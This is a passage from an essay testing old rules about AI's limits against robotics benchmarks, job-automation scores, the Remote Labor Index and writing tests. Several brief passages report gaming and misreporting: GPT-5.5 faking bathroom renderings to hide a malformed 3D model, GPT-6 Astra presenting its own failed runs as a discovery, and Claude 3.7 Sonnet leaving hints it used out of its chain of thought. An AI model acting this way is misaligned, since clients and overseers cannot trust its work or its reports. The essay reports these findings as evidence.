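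Narayanan's best example of a sudden breakthrough is computer vision, which people once cited as proof of the paradox. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had to identify which of 1,000 kinds of object a photograph showed, with five guesses per picture. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network, which they had trained for about six days on two graphics cards made for video games. All five of its guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next-best team. Within three years, the best networks made fewer errors than a practised person.

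The main ideas behind deep learning were older than Moravec's book, and Narayanan attributes the delay to the need for graphics chips. This explanation partly supports Moravec, who thought perception was hard because it took so much computation and expected robots to improve as computers became cheaper. Deep learning also needed data, and no collection of labelled photographs comparable to ImageNet in kind and size existed before 2009.

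Machines are still worse than people at some visual tasks, such as reading clocks. On BabyVision, a set of picture puzzles that need almost no language, the best model tested in January 2026 scored about 50%, below the level of six-year-olds, while adults scored 94%.

AI became reliable at reasoning outside closed games about a decade after it became reliable at sight, although Moravec's ranking puts reasoning first. By November 2026, AI reasoning extended to proofs of famous open problems.

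### Walking, lifting and folding

Robots have surpassed the mobility of a one-year-old, though that is a low standard. In April 2025 a humanoid robot called Tiangong Ultra finished a half-marathon in Beijing in 2 hours and 40 minutes, with one fall and three battery changes. Narayanan had used soccer as an example of a task that is easy for people and hard for AI. Eight months after his essay, in September 2026, Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) described a system that had played soccer in the real world after more than 140 years of simulated practice against itself. Robots can therefore now play soccer at some level, though not necessarily as well as a child in a playground.

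Handling objects has been harder. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models are among the leading systems for it. They include *vision-language-action models*, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In July 2026 the company published success rates for the second generation on Apollo, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik. The table gives most of the rates listed in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

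| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Pick up an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Pick up an object from a table | 68.4% |
| Pick up an object from the floor | 45.7% |
| Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Use a dustpan | 32% |

Less than four months later, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the next version. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reported large gains over an earlier model on some tasks. The success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

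On two working Mercedes-Benz production lines, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, Apollo 2 robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed and put them into the right containers. One model kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. They succeeded 96% of the time. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that the trial was a proof of concept and that Google hasn't disclosed how many attempts the robots made, how long they took or how fast the line was moving.

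It is also unclear what counted as one success. If the 96% applies to each bracket and a container holds ten, about a third of the containers would have a mistake. Preparation also helped. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that a few weeks of extra training had improved performance a lot, and that performance dropped only slightly on the real line.

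The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens' Erlangen plant* (April 2026) gave more detail on an earlier factory trial. It reported that a humanoid on wheels had moved 60 containers an hour for more than eight hours, with a success rate above 90%. At 90%, it would fail about 48 times in an eight-hour shift. Like Kiva's warehouse robots, it worked in a place where people had already arranged the objects for easy handling.

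Household jobs lack that advantage. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general-purpose language models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts in different scenes. It then had to do the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, keeping only the notes and code it had written.

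GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

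The piano and the abacus require some thought followed by simple, precise movements. Laundry requires almost no thought, but cloth changes shape whenever the robot touches it. These results look as Moravec would have expected. The conveyor task fits less well, because it consists almost entirely of handling an object and Astra did it perfectly.

Results like these depend heavily on how the model controls the robot. Researchers at Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that can already move the robot. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, describes a similar difference on a real two-armed robot. When GPT-6 Astra steered using what it saw, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a test of selecting objects, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it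 had to choose from a list of ready-made movements described in words, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts, on an easier test.

### Why robots have progressed more slowly

Lack of data is probably the most important reason. The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Nobody has a comparable record of how hands move and how hard they press. Simulation can fill the gap for running and kicking, which is how Skild's system got its 140 years of practice, but cloth and food are harder to simulate accurately.

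Robots also differ in shape, so data from one used to help little with training another, but that is changing. Google DeepMind (2025) found that Apollo could do tasks taught only to ALOHA 2, a two-armed research robot, and vice versa. By July 2026, according to Google DeepMind (2026), one of its models could adapt to a completely new robot with a few hours of data.

Hardware is probably part of the problem, since a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, far more than an ordinary robot hand has sensors. But robots often do better when a person controls them remotely, so their hands can't be the only obstacle. In *Google dévoile Gemini Robotics 2, une IA pour robot humanoïde*, a French report on the July results, Lellouche (2026) wrote that humanoids still can't do much without a human operator. It is also hard to blame the hands alone for the gap between unscrewing a light bulb and screwing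 one in, because Google used the same ones for both. Screwing a bulb in requires lining up the thread and noticing when it has gone in crooked. Better touch sensors would help with that, but the software would still have to learn how to use the signals.

Physical work also leaves less room for error. A language model can discard a thousand failed proofs and keep the one that passes the checker, but a robot can't undo breaking a plate. One reader quoted by 智东西 said of the Mercedes trial that the remaining 4% is what matters on an assembly line. The need to avoid mistakes helps explain why companies are slow to deploy robots, and it makes real-world practice expensive. But it doesn't explain why a robot still can't load a dishwasher in a simulation, where failures do no damage.

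Another possible explanation for the lag is that AI companies put less effort into robots than into text and code. Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, offers some evidence in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. The newest leaders control robots much better than their coding ability would predict, and Playground suspects that their developers have begun training them to do so. If so, the lag was partly due to companies' priorities, as Narayanan's argument implies.

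Playground measures progress by the odds that the best system will outscore π0, a leading robot model from 2024, on the same benchmark. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, and about every five weeks after the start of September 2026. The faster rate is based on less than three months of data and depends heavily on Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out eight days apart and together raised the odds about fivefold.

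Robots are still far from useful at the hardest jobs. On one benchmark that uses real robots, the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Playground calculates that the success rate would reach about nine in ten by late 2027 if the recent pace continues, but only about one in four at the pace of the previous two years.

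## The rule that AI needs one narrow task and many examples

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell published their narrow-task rule in the journal *Science* in December 2017. One of its eight criteria is having enough examples, and they expected a shortage to hold back machine learning in any field. This has happened in robotics, where progress has been slow partly because engineers have few recordings of how hands move. The other criteria include limits that other researchers proposed separately, such as Moravec's on physical skill and Chollet's on long reasoning.

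They meant the criteria to replace the routine-work rule, which they thought had described the previous wave of automation very well. They expected machine learning to affect a different set of tasks. For example, software could learn to pick out relevant documents for a lawyer but would have much more trouble interviewing a witness.

They limited the rule's scope, writing that machine learning was less likely to succeed at tasks that miss the criteria, "at least when using the currently dominant ML paradigm". By this they meant supervised learning, usually with deep networks. They expected other methods to suit other tasks. The project later planned separate criteria for robotics and other technologies, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Suitability for Machine Learning Rubric*.

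### A separate system for every task

In 2017, a company that wanted to automate a task with machine learning usually had to start a new project for it. Engineers decided exactly what the system should learn, collected and cleaned the data, tried different algorithms and settings, and built the result into the company's routine.

Suppose an online shop wants to sort customers' emails into complaints, questions and orders. Its staff label 20,000 old emails, and engineers train a network on them. The network can then do only that sorting. If the shop also wants to know which customers are angry, the staff have to label the emails again. *Machine Learning Will Change Jobs* (Spice, 2017) describes programs that needed even more examples, learning to detect skin cancer from more than 130,000 labelled pictures of skin lesions.

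Most of the eight criteria follow from this way of building systems. A task has to meet all eight to count as suitable, so the table's verdict on the can-do reading of each criterion depends on whether meeting it still makes success more likely. The verdict on the cannot-do reading depends on whether missing it still puts a task out of AI's reach.

| Criterion | Why it was true of supervised learning | What has happened since | Can-do reading | Cannot-do reading |
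|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs and outputs | A network learned to turn one kind of input into one kind of output. | Language models accept loosely worded requests, but still do better when the request is precise. | Holds | Wrong |
| Large digital sets of examples | With few examples, a network picks up accidental patterns. | General models take on new tasks from an instruction or a few examples. | Holds | Wrong for a single task |
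| Clear feedback and measurable goals | Training needs a score to improve. | Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, but models also write and give advice, which nobody can score exactly. | Holds strongly | Wrong as a strict limit, but a good guide to AI's weak points |
| No long reasoning that needs background knowledge or common sense | A network answered in one pass and knew only its training examples. | AI has proved famous open problems in mathematics. | Weak, since models fail at some tasks that need no reasoning | Wrong |
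| No need for a detailed explanation | A network's knowledge is spread over millions of connection strengths. | Models write fluent explanations but often leave out what influenced them. | Weak | Partly right |
| Tolerance for error | Learned procedures are statistical and rarely reach 100% accuracy. | Proof checkers can catch every error in a proof, but most work has no such check. | Holds | Wrong where a reliable check exists |
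| A task that does not change quickly | A network does well only if new cases resemble the old ones. | Models can look up current facts and learn new games as they play. | Holds | Mostly wrong |
| No dexterity, physical skill or mobility | Robots were clumsy outside controlled surroundings. | Robots can do some factory work but still fail at many household jobs. | Holds | Mostly right |

The criterion on explanations is hard to score because a language model can produce reasons for any answer. In 2017, a program could diagnose pneumonia as well as an expert but was poor at explaining how. A current model will explain its reading of a scan, but the explanation may not match what produced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its chain of thought only about a quarter of the time.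 So the criterion still holds when someone needs the true explanation, as a rejected loan applicant does, but no longer when a plausible one is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell were right that learned systems rarely reach 100% accuracy. In mathematics, developers addressed this by adding a program that checks the work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to rewrite it so that a computer can check every step. No program can check a diagnosis or a business plan in the same way, so people who use AI for those still have to tolerate errors or catch them themselves.

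Tasks that change quickly used to require retraining. Spam filters kept up because new emails to train on arrived faster than spammers changed their methods. A language model's built-in knowledge also goes out of date, but the model can search for newer information or read it in a document. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) notes that GPT-4 alone doesn't know what time it is, but "it's easy enough to give it a watch".

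The rule's positive claim, that AI can learn any task that meets all eight criteria, has held up well. Telling the time from a clock face is a good example, because engineers can generate as many labelled clock images as they like. In 2022, Charig Yang and colleagues at the University of Oxford trained a small dedicated network on computer-drawn clocks, and it read most of the clocks in ordinary photographs correctly. General models still struggled with ClockBench, a clock-reading test, in the spring of 2026. ClockBench is probably harder than reading those photographs, so the scores aren't comparable, but the task clearly suits the older method of training a dedicated network on many labelled examples.

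The main exceptions are tasks whose answer isn't in the data. In a study published in 2020, 160 research teams used thousands of facts about each of about 4,000 American families to predict outcomes such as school grades and evictions. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple formula that used four facts, even though the goal and the scoring were clear. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell might reply that the data set was small, or that it left out relevant inputs, since they also wrote that the training data should capture all of them. But nobody knew in advance which inputs were relevant.

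### Scoring 2,069 kinds of work

In *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock expanded the criteria into 23 statements about a work activity and used them to score work across the US economy. Workers recruited through a crowdsourcing website rated how far each statement applied to 2,069 activities in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined the ratings into a score for each activity, then used these to score more than 18,000 tasks and about 960 occupations. The average score was 3.47.

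| Lowest suitability for machine learning | Score | Highest suitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 2.78 | Concierges | 3.90 |
| Animal scientists | 3.09 | Mechanical drafters | 3.90 |
| Archaeologists | 3.11 | Morticians and funeral directors | 3.89 |
| Public address announcers | 3.13 | Credit authorisers | 3.78 |
| Plasterers and stucco masons | 3.14 | Brokerage clerks | 3.78 |

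Some of these look sensible, such as massage therapists and credit authorisers, but others are odd. Funeral directors spend much of their time with grieving families and dead bodies, and computers can now easily read an announcement aloud.

The ranking is also fragile, because half of all occupations scored between 3.40 and 3.50. Economists, at 3.46, were almost exactly average. A small change in how the raters understood a few statements could move an occupation past hundreds of others.

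Scores varied far more among tasks within the same job (a standard deviation of about 0.6) than between occupations (0.11). Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that machine learning could affect most occupations but that "few (if any) jobs can be fully automated". They expected employers to regroup tasks into new jobs, with machines doing the suitable tasks and people specialising in the rest.

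That conclusion depends less on the exact scores than the ranking does. Suppose a job consists of 20 different tasks, and AI can do 90% of all tasks in the economy. If the tasks in each job were a random selection, AI could do all 20 in only about 12% of such jobs. If AI could do 99% of all tasks, it could do all 20 in 82% of them. So the claim that AI does tasks but not jobs could stay true for a long time while AI improves, and then become false quite suddenly. Real jobs aren't random selections, and a job made up of similar tasks would be easier to automate completely.

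### How well did the scores predict exposure to language models?

Five years later, Rock worked with Eloundou and colleagues on a similar exercise for language models. They counted a task as exposed if a model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs to do it without lowering quality. People and GPT-4 rated the tasks separately.

Eloundou and colleagues then used a regression, which estimates how two measures move together while holding others constant, to compare exposure with earlier measures, including a version of the 2018 suitability scores. Occupations with higher suitability scores also had higher exposure. The link was statistically significant at the 1% level, but modest. On a scale from 0 to 100, an occupation one standard deviation higher in suitability was about 5 points higher in exposure when GPT-4 did the rating, and about 3.5 points higher when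 people did. Exposure had a standard deviation of more than 20 points. A simple correlation, which ignores the other measures, could be stronger or weaker.

Animal scientists had the second-lowest suitability score in 2018, but human raters in 2023 put them among the five occupations most exposed to language models. That may be because much of their work is reading, advising farmers and writing up research, which a language model can help with even if nobody has collected examples from animal science. Across occupations, suitability had almost no relationship with wages in 2018 (a correlation of −0.14), but in 2023 better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed.

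Exposure is only an estimate of what AI can do, so it can't show that the older scores were wrong. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by Frank and colleagues of a decade of such measures. The measures were only weakly correlated with one another, and some pairs were negatively correlated. No single measure predicted the risk of unemployment well, but a combination of several did much better. The paper also describes a study in which Yin and colleagues had three newer models apply the 2023 instructions and found a 3.6-fold difference in average exposure.

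### One model for many tasks

The rule assumed that a machine learns each task separately. GPT-3 was the first widely known system to contradict that assumption. OpenAI trained it in 2020 on about 300 billion words and word fragments.

With GPT-3, the online shop no longer needs 20,000 labelled emails. Somebody types a few short emails, each followed by the right label, and then adds a new email with no label. The most likely next word is the missing label, so the model writes it. Nothing inside the network changes, because the examples are just part of the text the model continues. To find angry customers instead, the shop only needs to type different examples.

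The model can do this because ordinary text is full of patterns that repeat. A phrase book follows each English sentence with its French translation, and a quiz page alternates questions and answers. A network predicts the rest of such a text better if it works out the pattern from the first few lines, so training reinforces this. The network learns a general ability to pick up a task from its context, although nobody labelled any examples of it.

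In OpenAI's tests on three-digit addition, GPT-3 got about a third of the sums right when it saw only the question, and about 80% right when it saw 50 solved sums first. The researchers searched its training text for 2,000 of the sums and found only 17, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

At first, this flexibility came with lower quality, and following the narrow-task rule in 2020 would still have produced a better system. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, GPT-3 scored about 72 out of 100 with 32 examples of each task, while the best network trained specifically for the tests scored 89.

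The gap closed within three years. In 2022, OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 on instructions paired with good answers written by people, and on people's rankings of the model's own answers. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Users could now describe a task instead of finding examples of it. In March 2023, GPT-4 beat the best specially trained systems on six of the seven academic benchmarks that OpenAI reported. Eloundou and colleagues noted that translation, classification and writing code had each previously needed a specialised model, built by experts with data from that field.

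Developers then connected the models to search engines, programs and computer screens, so that one system could combine many skills in one task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's 2026 model can fill in a US tax return, design a circuit board, format a legal document and build a video game. It also reports a score of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can direct more than a thousand other agents.

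AI still needs examples. General models need far more data than any email sorter did, and developers add practice problems for the skills they want most. But the examples no longer have to come from the task itself, so the number of examples a company owns is now a poor guide to whether AI can help it.

### From single tasks to whole projects

The idea that AI does tasks but not whole jobs has outlasted most of the criteria behind it. Mitchell told Spice that programs which detect skin cancer would not replace dermatologists, who would "become better dermatologists" and have more time for patients. The Remote Labor Index tests complete freelance projects, which fall between a task and a job.

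*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed. The researchers got most of the projects by hiring freelancers on the website Upwork and buying samples of their past work. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, audio production, game development and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200. The agent gets the client's written brief and the input files, and has to produce the finished work.

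Three people then compare each result with the professional's. They decide by majority vote whether it meets the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Manus, the best agent in October 2025, had a rate of 2.5%. The projects it passed were mostly cheap, worth a total of $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%.

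The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported much higher scores the following July, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the scores of the newest models.

| Agent | Reported | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% |
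| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

Clark (2026) reported the July figure for Fable 5 as 16.1% in *Import AI 464*, but the difference is too small to matter. The best score rose about sixteenfold in 13 months and more than doubled between two versions of the same model.

Better equipment accounts for some of the increase. By July, each agent had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would. This is still a fair test of what AI can do, since a freelancer also has software and can ask a colleague for comments. The testers capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project, not far below the $200 that the median project had cost a human client.

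The index could be too hard or too easy as a test of freelance work. It compares the agent with a freelancer who completed the project successfully, but a second freelancer given the same brief would presumably fall short sometimes too. Coding is one of AI's strengths, yet the index leaves out back-end programming, the behind-the-scenes part of a website or app, because the results are hard to judge on the testers' platform.

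On the other hand, the professional who did the work supplied the brief and files, so the agent starts with everything it needs, whereas real clients forget things and change their minds. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and acknowledged that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than people on such projects.

A score of 41.3% therefore contradicts the strong version of the claim, that AI can help with pieces of a project but can't deliver a whole one. The 2018 conclusion about jobs still stands, because a freelance designer also has to find clients, work out what they want and respond when they don't like the work.

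*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) measured how closely US companies' share prices moved with the total use of AI agents. Companies with a one-standard-deviation stronger link had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months, and the difference was concentrated in jobs below senior level. After accounting for agents, Tsyvinski found no significant link between general AI use and postings. This fits the idea that AI reduces hiring more when it can carry work through many steps, but a link with share prices is an indirect measure of what AI does inside a company.

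Some clients are also regrouping work much as Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients were combining tasks in new ways and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours of work.

### What the agents still get wrong

In 2025, many failures were basic. Mazeika and colleagues found that 17.6% of the agents' results contained corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete, such as a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Results were inconsistent in 14.8% of cases, such as a house that changed its appearance from one picture to the next. The most common problem, in 45.6% of cases, was work that wasn't good enough. Some results had more than one of these faults.

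By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was describing subtler failures. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5 produced a convincing ring, but the small prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model and then used an image generator to fake the pictures, which looked fine, so the flaws were visible only in the model.

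The agents' success rate stayed level or rose slightly as projects took professionals longer, unlike in METR's software tasks. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and programming projects that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music and at testing a game as it ran, which a skilled person can do fairly quickly. Many of the failures in both years occurred because the agents couldn't look at the work, or listen to it, and notice what was wrong.

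Office work shows a similar pattern. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular tasks from their research group, Epoch AI, and marked the results against the standards for human staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements. They were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that need judgment. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models it was studying.

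Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces if an employee had submitted it. But Epoch had already dropped the task of making basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. The newer models in Hong's later test also fell short.

### Which criteria aged best?

The criteria on dexterity and clear feedback have aged better than the other six, and dexterity has been the more accurate limit. Since 2017, plasterers, whose work requires dexterity, have faced little competition from robots, but translators have faced a great deal from AI even though translation has no single right answer.

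Brynjolfsson and Mitchell may have been right about dexterity for the wrong reason, though. They attributed the limit more to mechanical hands and arms than to machine learning, but later evidence points at least as much to software and missing data. Hardware usually improves slowly, but software can improve quickly once somebody finds the data or a way to do without it, so the criterion may stop being true with less warning than they expected.

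Language models can do some tasks that lack clear feedback. They write speeches and comfort people, although nobody can measure exactly how well. But the clear-feedback criterion correctly identified the work in which AI would improve fastest. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell even expected machines to take over some creative work if a computer could evaluate the results, and gave the example of software that had designed a heat exchanger to meet set requirements for weight, strength and cooling.

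The criterion that results can be reliably judged has held up better than the criteria on narrow tasks and large sets of examples as training methods have changed. Those two described what supervised learning needed, and general models meet that need in another way. Every kind of training needs some signal that one result is better than another, and an unreliable signal can teach the model the wrong thing.

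The Remote Labor Index shows how hard it is to get a good training signal for ordinary professional work. It built an AI judge to replace its human judges and adjusted it until it agreed with them about older agents. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges had passed 6.3%. It ranked the agents in roughly the right order but gave the newest ones pass rates two to three times too high. Training an agent to satisfy that judge could therefore produce more work like the fake bathrooms.

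## The rule that creative and social work is safe from machines

In 2013, Frey and Osborne expected machines to struggle with creative work mainly because there is seldom a reliable way to score it. They named three "engineering bottlenecks" that would hold automation back: creative intelligence, social intelligence, and complex perception and manipulation. They thought occupations that depend on these were "unlikely to be substituted by computer capital over the next decade or two". The physical bottleneck is close to Moravec's paradox. The other two would protect writers, scientists, teachers and managers, who work largely with ideas and words.

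"The Future of Employment" defined a creative idea as one that is both new and valuable. Newness seemed easy, since programs had been producing original drawings and music for decades. The hard part was telling a program which results were good, because tastes vary between cultures and change over time, and nobody can write down exactly what makes a joke funny. For social intelligence, the paper cited the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest in which judges exchanged typed messages with a person and a program and had to say which was which. The programs kept failing to convince the judges, mainly because people rely on common sense that is hard to put into words.

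Both arguments assume that someone has to state the knowledge explicitly. Frey and Osborne had already dropped that assumption for driving, translation and legal research, where they expected data to be enough. They didn't extend this to taste or conversation, although they noted that a computer could in principle make a subtle joke if it had knowledge as rich as a person's and a way to measure the joke's subtlety.

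### How 70 judgments became 47%

They reached their well-known figure, 47% of US employment at high risk, in four steps:

1. With a group of machine learning researchers, they chose the 70 occupations they felt surest about, out of 702, and labelled each one 1 or 0. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought that, given enough data, the best existing equipment could do all of its tasks.
2. They described every occupation by nine ratings from the O*NET database. Two of the ratings cover creativity (originality and knowledge of fine arts), four cover social skill (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others), and three cover dexterity and cramped workplaces.
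3. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from the 70 labelled examples how the ratings relate to the labels. It gives each occupation a score f and turns that into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)). A score of 0 becomes 50%, and a score of −3 becomes 4.7%.
4. They ran the classifier on all 702 occupations and added up the jobs in those with a probability above 70%. These made up 47% of about 138 million jobs. Another 33% were in occupations below 30%.

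To check the classifier, the researchers hid half of the labels and had it predict them, repeating this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. This shows that the researchers' judgments were consistent, but not that they were right. If they were wrong to think that originality protects a job, the classifier would have learned and reproduced the mistake. Its results also contradicted some of the labels. The researchers had labelled surveyors automatable and economists not, but the classifier gave surveyors a 38% probability of automation and economists 43%.

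The ratings describe how demanding a job is for people, which may be a poor guide to how demanding it is for machines. O*NET's example of low manual dexterity is screwing in a light bulb, a task Google DeepMind's humanoid still failed more than half the time in July 2026.

| Occupation | Estimated probability of automation |
|---|---|
| Elementary school teachers | 0.4% |
| Mental health counsellors | 0.5% |
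| Composers and music directors | 1.5% |
| Fashion designers | 2.1% |
| Lawyers | 3.5% |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% |
| Software developers (applications) | 4.2% |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% |
| Graphic designers | 8.2% |
| Physicists | 10% |
| Reporters | 11% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% |
| Computer programmers | 48% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% |

These are estimates of the chance that machines could do an entire occupation, so an AI that writes a good story doesn't refute the 3.8% for writers. But readers can easily take the list to mean simply that creative and social jobs are safe.

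Chakrabarti (2018) quoted Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google in China, as naming two kinds of work that would last: creative jobs, such as those of scientists, storytellers and artists, and compassionate jobs built on trust between people. He said AI would take all the jobs that need little creativity or compassion. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Powerful—And Misunderstood*, Lee (2019) wrote that creative and compassionate jobs were "not at risk at all". One of his reasons was that AI needs a goal to optimise and so "cannot invent". He also thought that AI lacks empathy, and that even if it could fake empathy, nobody would want a chatbot to tell them they have cancer. That last claim is about what patients want, so it could be true however capable AI becomes.

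### What Frey and Osborne changed in 2023

Ten years after their study, when GPT-4 was in wide use, Frey and Osborne asked in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* whether they had underestimated automation. They conceded that AI could now replace people in many "virtual settings", so that if people can do a task remotely, a machine can potentially do it too. They expected telemarketers, travel agents and call centre operators to disappear. They also accepted that AI could do creative work that recombines existing ideas.

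They then narrowed what they considered safe. They expected people to keep handling long-standing relationships that benefit from meeting in person, since language models have no bodies, and to keep producing radically new creative work. They thought AI might write another Batman plot but not *The Seventh Seal*, Ingmar Bergman's 1957 film about a knight who plays chess with Death. Their main example was *Fountain*, the urinal that Marcel Duchamp presented as art in 1917. They argued that no combination of impressionist paintings leads to it, and that nobody could say in advance what a program should optimise to come up with it. Frey told Meyer (2023), in *‘Generative AI is not yet an automation technology’*, that AI was suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs".

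They also thought language models might be near their limits. Developers had already used much of the internet as training data. Many people expected Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end around 2025. GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and it wasn't clear that investors would pay for much larger models. A shorter article, *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI* (Frey and Osborne, 2023), added that a model trained on the whole web will write like the average of the web, since "average input yields average output."

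The ceiling is the easiest of these claims to check, and it was wrong in any sense that would have mattered to a reader. Since GPT-4, the 50% time horizon of the best public models has grown from minutes to more than a day. Frey and Osborne had said that larger models alone would not be enough, and had made an exception for "major breakthroughs". Chain of thought and reinforcement learning on checkable answers may count as breakthroughs, but if they do, the exception is so broad that the forecast rules out very little. Frey and Osborne also said in a footnote that invented facts might be fixable where there is a clear benchmark of truth, and models have improved most in those areas.

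They also claimed that generative AI was not an automation technology, because a person had to write the prompt and then select and edit the result. This described ChatGPT fairly well in 2023. It fits agents less well, since the best of them can now deliver about two in five of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### When is a narrower rule still a rule?

Frey and Osborne openly corrected their rule when the evidence changed, listing what machines could now do that they had not expected. Authors should be free to make such corrections, but a corrected rule is only useful if people can still apply it in advance and some possible result would count against it.

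The rule that work that depends on in-person relationships is safe from machines passes this test. Anyone can see whether a job is done in person, and if patients trusted a robot carer as much as a human one, that would be strong evidence against the rule.

Radical novelty is much harder to test. People often need years to agree that a work was a breakthrough, and the organisers of the 1917 exhibition refused to show *Fountain*. Critics can also describe almost any new work as a recombination once they know a machine made it. The definition of creativity had already moved toward excluding recombination. In 2013, Frey and Osborne described "unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas" as one process of human creativity. In 2023, they used nearly the same words for what AI does, and contrasted it with the conceptual leaps they thought it could not make.

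The narrower rule, that only radical novelty is safe, also covers far fewer people. Hardly any of the graphic designers and reporters on the 2013 list make leaps like Duchamp's, and nobody expects them to.

Steele (2024), in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Affect Employment?*, revised the bottlenecks differently. She acknowledged that recent AI had challenged the creativity bottleneck, and she replaced it with "vision and strategy", meaning work in which people set their own goals. She then marked whether each of 41 work activities needs this, flexible dexterity, or an understanding of what other people think and feel, which makes her rule easy to apply in advance. But she also discussed a rival measure that rated teachers and mental health counsellors as highly exposed to AI, and called those ratings implausible, partly because such jobs involve working with people. A measure of exposure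 should itself help to test whether working with people protects a job.

### Blind tests of writing

If language models can only match the average writer, readers should prefer the work of trained writers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested this with graduates of leading American creative writing programmes and three AI models from 2024. The graduates and the models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, including Nobel laureates. Then 28 readers with the same training as the writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages without knowing which were written by AI, making 10,920 judgments in all.

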